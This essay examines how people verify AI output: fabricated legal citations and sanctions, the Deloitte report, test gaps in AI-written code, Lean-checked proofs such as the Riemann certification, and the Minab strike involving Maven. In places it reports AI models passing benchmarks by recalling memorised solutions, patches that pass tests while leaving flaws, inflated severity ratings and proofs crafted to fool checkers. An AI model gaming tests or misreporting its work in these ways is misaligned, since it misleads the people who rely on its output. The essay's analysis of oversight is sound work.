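An Oregon federal court dealt with a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. As Vaquill describes the order, lawyers had deleted the false cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up.

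The evidence that errors are shifting from invented cases to misdescribed ones consists mostly of examples like these. A November article in *Texas Lawyer*, which Robert cites, suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. However, Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* already recorded seven misrepresented authorities alongside ten fabricated ones, so misdescription is not new. It may be more visible now that fewer filings cite cases that don't exist.

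One technical reason to expect the shift is that legal research tools increasingly retrieve real decisions before they write. Retrieval should prevent many invented cases, but it does not ensure that the model describes the decisions correctly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Four hours to check 40 citations

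Suppose a lawyer needs six minutes to open each decision a brief cites, find the right page and compare it with the brief. A brief with 40 citations then takes four hours to check. If AI saved three hours of drafting, the lawyer has lost an hour by using it.

How long verification takes depends on which errors the lawyer wants to catch. Confirming that a case exists might take a minute and a half, or one hour for the whole brief. The lawyer would still save two hours, but this check would have caught few of the errors in *Leiske v. Kidd*. Reading enough of each decision to judge whether it supports the argument might take 15 minutes, or ten hours in total.

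A lawyer who researches without AI also has to read the decisions, but does so before citing them, so much of the checking is done by the time the draft is finished. Comparing only drafting times makes AI look more efficient than it is.

Checking a sample of citations takes less time but works only for very bad briefs. If 10 of a brief's 40 citations are false, a lawyer who checks 10 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one and learning that the whole brief needs checking. If two are false, the chance is only 44%. A court may penalise a lawyer for a single invented case, so sampling gives poor protection against drafts with few false citations, the kind a fairly good AI produces.

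Better AI has not steadily reduced the need for checking. Liu and colleagues asked eight successive free versions of ChatGPT to write the same 92 legal documents. About 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version, from 2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or had a different name, so these figures exclude real cases that ChatGPT misdescribed.

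If errors are independent, a brief with 40 citations would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lower rate and a 93% chance at the higher one. OpenAI has since released models that may do better. Newer models tended to include more citations in each document, and GPT-4o cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. Its arguments might therefore fit the client's situation more closely, but a lawyer is less likely to know the cases and notice a mistake.

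### The Deloitte welfare review

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations gave Deloitte a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises welfare recipients who do not meet requirements such as attending appointments. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, contained references to books and articles that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court case.

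Deloitte (2025) explained what had happened in a letter to the Department of Finance, which later released it under freedom of information law. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based system to analyse computer code. After finishing the review, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o models, for two jobs that they regarded as part of publishing.

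For one task, the staff gave the AI a summary they had prepared of Deanna Amato's court case against the government over a welfare debt, and asked it to shorten the summary. The letter does not mention the invented quotation, but this step is a likely source, because a model asked to condense a passage can add words that were never in it.

The other job was to complete and format the citations according to a style guide. Deloitte gave the AI the draft citations and its full list of sources. If a page number is missing, a language model may fill the gap with something plausible, where a human editor would look it up or leave it blank. This was probably a case of bad output from fairly good input, although the incomplete citations made errors more likely.

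Deloitte's staff had been trained to review all AI output against source materials. The company wrote that they did review the output and corrected some errors but missed others. If Deloitte's source list was complete, software could easily have compared the references that went into the AI with those that came out and marked every new one.

The employment department accepted the report without catching the errors. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, and alerted the media. On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four references. Two were to books that Crawford had supposedly published with the same press in the same year. Deloitte investigated and confirmed that AI had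 caused errors in the citations, and a further review found more.

Rudge could spot the book quickly because he knew the field. A civil servant without that knowledge would have had to look up each reference, and the government had paid Deloitte partly to avoid such work. The firm later agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

Deloitte's two accounts of its review are hard to reconcile. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with their training and the firm's policies. In an apology to the employment department dated 14 October, it accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). If the September letter is right, the review happened but was not good enough, whereas the apology suggests that at least part of it did not happen. These failures need different remedies, because stricter enforcement helps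 only if the prescribed review would have caught the errors.

### Who has a reason to look

An opponent in court can gain a great deal by finding a false citation, because the discovery weakens the other side's argument and credibility, and sometimes the court makes the offender pay for the search. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case that a federal judge ended as a penalty. The judge then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

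A consultant's report usually has no such opponent to check it. The consultants want to finish the job, and the officials who commissioned the report may be embarrassed if it proves unreliable. Outsiders can check a published report, but not one the client keeps private, and nobody pays them to do it. Errors then come to light by chance or through somebody with a separate interest, such as the academic who recognised a colleague's name in Deloitte's report.

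In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of hallucinations* that a KPMG report on AI contained invented material, and cited a warning from GPTZero about a rise in false citations. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has a commercial interest in publicity about such errors. That is a reason to check its findings, but others can easily confirm each false reference. In the same month, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases in which AI-invented material had embarrassed governments.

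Scientific papers are an intermediate case, because journals ask other researchers to review them but rarely pay for it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. Preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Reviewers are usually experts in the subject, but expertise is apparently not enough without a reason to check every reference.

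This comparison does not prove that readers catch a larger share of false citations in court, since nobody knows how many they miss. Opponents also differ in their ability to check citations. A company's lawyers can check every case that an unrepresented person cites, but that person may lack access to a commercial database and cannot easily check the lawyers' citations. Both sides may also rely on AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue.

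Even when the opponent finds the errors, a lawyer who skips four hours of verification has passed that work to opposing counsel, court staff and the judge, each of whom may have to do it separately. Searching for a case that doesn't exist can take longer than reading one that does, because the searcher has to rule out a wrong date or a misspelt name.

### Sanctions and certification

Courts have fined lawyers, ordered them to pay the other side's costs and suspended some from practice. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These figures include both fines and payments towards legal fees.

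A $3,000 penalty may be a weak deterrent. At $300 an hour, a lawyer who skips a four-hour check saves $1,200. The penalty alone would outweigh that saving only if the lawyer had more than a 40% chance of paying it. Damage to the lawyer's reputation or suspension may matter more. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, in addition to fines of $2,500 each.

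The penalty can also fall on clients who did nothing wrong. ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations* reports that the Alabama Supreme Court threw out an appeal by two people who had sued their uncle over family trusts, because their lawyer had filed briefs full of misquoted and non-existent authorities. The court also punished the lawyer.

There is little evidence that sanctions have reduced the problem. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. The number might have risen even faster without sanctions, since more lawyers were using AI and more opponents were looking for its mistakes. Quarterly totals have fallen recently, but better models could have caused that.

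Lawyers caught citing fake cases do not always check their later filings. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more fake cases. Some lawyers have instead lied about their errors. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without revealing that the errors came from an AI platform.

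Courts have tried to discourage invented citations by treating lawyers who are honest about them more leniently. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. This leniency should help courts correct the record sooner, but it does less to prevent the original error, because a lawyer can decide to be honest after someone else finds it.

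Other courts require certification. After a man representing himself filed a motion with false citations, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* required him to certify his use of the technology. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm whose lawyers it suspended. UNC Law Library mentions a rule change in a southern US state that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule for all its cases but decided against it.

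A certificate reminds people of the risk when they file, which may help someone without a lawyer who does not know that AI invents cases. It adds less for lawyers, whose signature already makes them responsible for what they file. Pfefferkorn expects that some will certify that they understand the risk and then file false citations anyway. The lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell had done something very similar by completing the training. A better test would compare the number of false citations in random samples of filings from similar courts with and without the requirement, instead of waiting for complaints.

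Sobel, Liu and Park argue that courts should not treat a false citation differently because AI produced it, since it takes the same form as a human mistake. This would spare judges the difficult job of working out where an error came from and remove an incentive to lie about using AI. Knowing the source still has some practical value, because a judge who knows that AI wrote one false citation has reason to check every other citation in the document.

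### Software that checks citations

Software could reduce the work of verification for everyone, including the judge. Charlotin has built a tool called PelAIkan that checks references and looks for hallucinations. Detecting invented cases is fairly simple if the software has access to a complete collection of decisions. To detect other hallucinations, it has to interpret the text, which it can get wrong.

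In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors when it could search legal databases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct. It took an average of 15.3 steps to check each excerpt. Some failures happened because the system could not access the decisions or their page numbers, which a better model alone would not fix. Liu and colleagues recommend making decisions and page numbers freely available, which would also help people who cannot afford a commercial database.

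Software that raises many false alarms could still save time. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false, and these figures imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 40% of the sound ones. If a brief contained 40 citations, three of them false, the software would flag about 17 at the same rates, including two or three of the false ones. A lawyer who checked only those 17 would need about an hour and three-quarters, instead of four hours to check all 40, but would leave at least one false citation in the brief nearly half the time.

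That trade-off may be reasonable for a judge's staff, who would otherwise have time to check only a few citations, but it is a poor one for the lawyer who signs the brief and is responsible for every citation in it. The lawyer could use the software to decide which citations to check first and still read the other 23 decisions, but then the check would take four hours again.

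## Computer code and mathematical proofs that machines can check

A programmer can run AI-written code to see whether it works, which a lawyer cannot do with a brief. Mathematicians can go further and have a computer check every step of a proof. In November 2026, they certified a 17-million-line AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way within a day. People still have to make sure the computer checks for the right thing, and in programming they have often got that wrong.

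### What tests leave to the reviewer

When someone proposes a change to a shared program, a reviewer sees which lines it adds and removes. The reviewer checks that the change solves the stated problem without damaging anything else, then either merges it into the program or asks for corrections. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, maintainers make this decision. The job is much the same when an AI wrote the change, except that an AI can write changes faster than anyone can read them.

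Automated tests catch some of the mistakes in code. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. An online shop might test that a 10% discount on a £50 order gives £45, which would catch a program that added the discount instead of subtracting it. The test would not show that the program also saved card numbers in a file every employee could open, or that the new code duplicated a function the program already had. It also would not catch a violation of an unwritten rule, such as keeping the original price on the invoice for the accountants.

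METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much the tests miss. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have refused to merge about half of the AI changes that passed. They refused some over style or project standards, and others because the change broke other code or did not fix the original problem.

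The adjustment was large because the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They considered most of these changes nearly ready, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. METR planted no defects, so the study cannot show how many the maintainers missed. The AI models had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

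Security is harder to test because an attacker looks for the cases nobody tried. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in real software. A repair counted as successful if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Some repairs closed only some of the routes. Others passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw, so a reviewer who trusted the tests would have approved them. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the models would probably do better on routine ones.

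### More reports than people can check

AI also finds flaws in existing software faster than people can confirm and repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for security flaws. Anthropic has also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of the results.

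VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger listed 37,966 findings by 2 November. Only 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. At an hour each, assessing the 4,866 reports would take one maintainer more than two and a half years of full-time work, not including any repairs.

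Most findings had not reached a maintainer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that independent human review is "the rate limiting step". Delay creates more work because other people find the same flaws in the meantime. Findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November.

In October Anthropic launched a scanning service for open-source projects that choose to join. VulnCheck says the service shifts the work of validation to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. They had yet to assess the other nine. Claude's severity ratings are also an unreliable guide to which reports to read first. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had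 rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

The figure of 217 probably understates the number of fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Even so, poor record-keeping is unlikely to explain a backlog of thousands of unresolved reports.

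### Faulty tests

Tests are input too, and people can get them wrong. Each task in SWE-bench Verified consists of a real bug report and hidden tests, and a model solves a task only if its repair passes every test. When OpenAI prepared the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

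| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | The tests need a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions |
| Tests demand things the task did not ask for | 18.8% | The task describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because its model found them difficult, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 82 of the 500 would be faulty, or 16%. Each of those 82 had passed review by three experts working separately.

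Such tests reject correct work if a programmer repairs the first bug in the table properly but gives the function a different name. A model that saw the original repair during training may remember the name and pass. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the task did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the option.

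Tests reward incomplete work when they check too little. If the online shop's only test is the £50 order, a program that takes £5 off every order will pass. A developer who trained a model on such tests would be teaching it to take £5 off every order.

OpenAI first recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited the benchmark, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be real solutions, but the score does not show which.

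### Grading on whether a maintainer would merge the change

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed instead to judge a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. They work at Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent. Their benchmark combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers write for each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these criteria cover whether the code behaves correctly, leaves existing functions undamaged, has a clean style and follows the project's conventions.

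Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October 2026, with larger tasks and stricter criteria. The score is a weighted total, but a solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero. If keeping card numbers private were a blocking criterion, a neat and accurate discount function that exposed them would get zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Cognition reports that models still have trouble with unstated constraints.

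This is a better measure of useful work than tests alone, because the maintainers have written down many of the requirements they would normally leave unwritten. The criteria can still omit something, and a maintainer might decide differently after seeing the change. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had accepted.

### How a proof checker works

Tests try a program on some inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Lean is a language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Consider the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so call the two numbers 2k and 2m. Their sum is

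2k + 2m = 2(k + m)

which is also twice a whole number. In Lean, the author writes out the definition of "even", the statement and the steps of the proof. A part of the software called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. It accepts the step above because the distributive law, which Lean's library already contains, allows it. If the author had written 2(k − m), the kernel would reject the proof. It applies the same rules to a proof of two lines or two million, whoever wrote it.

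People still have to read three parts. The first is the statement, since the author might have proved only that an even number plus itself is even. The second is the definitions, because if "even" meant twice some fraction, every whole number would be even and the theorem would be worthless. The third is the assumptions, or axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. An author who added "every number is even" as an axiom could prove the theorem in one step.

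Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, so a reader can spot an unexpected one quickly. Misleading definitions are harder to find. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny wrote seven tiny Lean files. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one seems to prove that 1 is prime. Three of these false proofs passed every automatic check, including a separate checker, because they changed what the symbols or terms meant. Only someone who read the definitions could catch them. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* similarly notes that anybody can call a statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" and then prove something else.

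A formal statement can also be wrong through an honest mistake. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The version looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would soon come to light, because the statement is false and so has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and nothing seems wrong.

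In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that it did.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Reading one at 50 pages a day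 would take almost 14 years.

The people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions Buzzard published eight days earlier.

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib |
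| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem it proves with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, by different developers and in different programming languages, accepted it |

Computers did nearly all the work on the last three questions, which took considerable computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores.

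The first question required human judgement, and the Riemann hypothesis was a fortunate case because Mathlib already had the necessary definitions. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had also described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof existed, so they could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. Mathlib is also heavily used. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors, so a wrong definition has a good chance of causing a problem that somebody notices.

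For other theorems, the statement alone is long. Buzzard describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a random mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

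A certificate for Lean code also does not cover a written article that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, with the Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. The theorem that Lean checked still stands, but a mathematician who wants to learn the argument from the article must check its steps as they would for any other written proof.

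### When the checker is wrong

Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it.

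Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival proof assistant, took the episode as evidence against independent checkers. He wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case of one catching an error that the original kernel missed. De Moura replied, in effect, that an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught this one. Both points are fair. Two checkers with unrelated bugs give good protection against accidental errors, which are unlikely to trigger both bugs. They give less protection against a proof that a person or an AI has built to get past both, because the failures are then no longer independent. For this reason, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious.

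Joachim Breitner responded to the bugs with a checker called con-leche and a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that the mathematicians checking the Riemann proof turned to con-leche soon after he finished it. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Faults in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still cause errors, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language. Some trust is always needed, but it is now placed in a few programs that many people examine rather than in 17 million lines that nobody has read.

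### Work without a formal specification

A specification defines what an output must do or satisfy. With a proof checker, the reviewer checks the specification instead of the output, which saves a great deal of time if the specification is short and people agree on what it means. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis meets both conditions, but most software specifications meet them only in part.

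Amazon Web Services uses Lean for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then run it and the program customers use on the same inputs to check that they agree. The proofs cover every case in the model, but the engineers compare the program with the model by testing, so a difference on an untested input could still get through.

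Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes an entire blogging website written in Lean and asks whether it could be correct by construction. The answer is "Partly", because Lean checks proofs of a few properties and the rest is ordinary programming with ordinary tests. A property such as a page's ease of use would be hard even to state formally.

A computer can check even less of a doctor's summary or a consultant's report exactly. Software can confirm that every dose in a summary also appears in the patient's record, just as it can confirm that a cited case exists, but it cannot prove that the summary leaves out nothing important, because nobody has a formal definition of "important". A green tick beside the doses could make a doctor less likely to look for omissions, as the flight simulator's aid made students less likely to watch the gauges.

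Exact checking also does not fix a wrong specification. Even if Lean had proved that the hospital software predicted cost as well as possible, cost would still have been the wrong thing to predict.

Reviewers outside mathematics can still borrow the habit of writing down what they require before they see the output. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of 100 supply contracts could first list what each summary must report, such as the notice period, the penalties and the renewal date. If the list takes an hour to write, that is 36 seconds per contract. The lawyer or a colleague can then check each item against the contract, and a fluent summary is less likely to distract them from a missing penalty. But a summary can still omit an unusual clause that nobody thought to list, and somebody has to read the contract to find it.

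## The Minab school strike and human approval of military targets

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike killed about 120 children at a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of the naval base next door, and US officials say American targeting data still listed it as military. The US military requires a person to approve every target, but someone who sees only an outdated record has little chance of noticing that it is wrong.

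*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, and can suggest and rank targets.

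### How firm the evidence is

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that investigators submitted them in April to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. A US official told Cohen the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Most information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

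| Part of the account | Standing |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Well established from video, satellite images and US officials, though Washington had not publicly accepted responsibility by September |
| The school was separate from the base by about 2016 | Established from satellite images |
| US targeting data still listed the building as military | Reported: unnamed officials told several news organisations |
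| An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 | Reported: unnamed officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Reported: three unnamed sources told CNN |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Disputed: officials involved in the Pentagon review say so, but earlier official accounts blamed ordinary human error |
| Who approved the target | Unknown |

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake could have caused it, but doubted that anyone could produce a conclusive report.

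### How the school stayed on the target list

A wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A Bloomberg investigation found a football pitch, painted walls and playground markings in a 2018 satellite image, according to Torpey's summary in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

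The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the military's main target database. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command received DIA data that labelled the school as a military target, and its officers used the data to create coordinates for the strike. Those officers are responsible for checking the data they receive. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers should update it with recent satellite images.

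At least one analyst had noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, and the finding never reached the people who chose the targets. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

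Accounts differ on how old the information was. The Decoder says the images were seven years old. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's reporting for the state news agency Xinhua, says the school was among the targets with ten-year-old intelligence. If the images dated from 2019, they should already have shown the playground, so their age cannot be the whole explanation. Reviewers may have seen the changes without recognising a school, or looked only for signs that the base was still in use.

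### Warnings about old data

Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that staff had to update information about Iranian targets before using it, according to 袁. Cohen's sources say that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. Pentagon leaders were pressing for more targets, and analysts prioritized missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces. Many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the war began.

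Analysts could have checked the Minab site months before the attack, because a building stays where it is. Updating just before an attack makes sense for mobile targets, since yesterday's location may be useless. Commanders could also have postponed strikes on lower-priority buildings until someone had looked at a recent image.

The warnings may have been easy to dismiss because they apparently covered Iranian targets in general. A warning on every record does not help an analyst find the few that are dangerously wrong, but it is a good reason to check the whole list before approving it.

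A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Torpey, the mission concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond mere negligence". A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

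### The dispute over Maven

Officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates and that the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. Users who expected this may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance, much as students in the flight simulator experiments missed events that their aid did not flag.

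A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. Palantir may be right about who is to blame, but that does not settle whether Maven contributed to the strike. Software can work as its contract requires and still contribute to an accident if its users think it performs a check that it does not.

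After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) describes how the company's marketing now emphasizes civilian protection. The features suggest that a useful check was technically possible, but they might still have missed the school without access to recent images or to the separate tool that held the analyst's note.

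The role of Anthropic's language model, Claude, is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, also said humans always make the final decision. In these statements, neither man said what information the person making the decision had or how long they spent on it.

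### Review time per target

Nobody has published how many people reviewed the first day's targets or how long they took, so the table is only an illustration. It assumes 1,000 targets and one 12-hour shift.

| Assumed staffing | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One senior officer approves every target | 43 seconds |
| 20 analysts, with one analyst reading each target | 14 minutes |
| 20 analysts, with two analysts reading each target separately | 7 minutes per reading |
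| 100 analysts, with one analyst reading each target | 72 minutes |

An officer with 43 seconds can read a summary but cannot investigate it. If comparing old and new images and searching the web for a site takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 analysts. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite images have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at US military commands. These analysts had other work, but the military probably could have done such a check.

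Reviewers also had time before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. The Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets. By 11 March the two countries had hit about 8,900 targets, so even 9,000 hours would average about one hour per target, including the time spent finding it.

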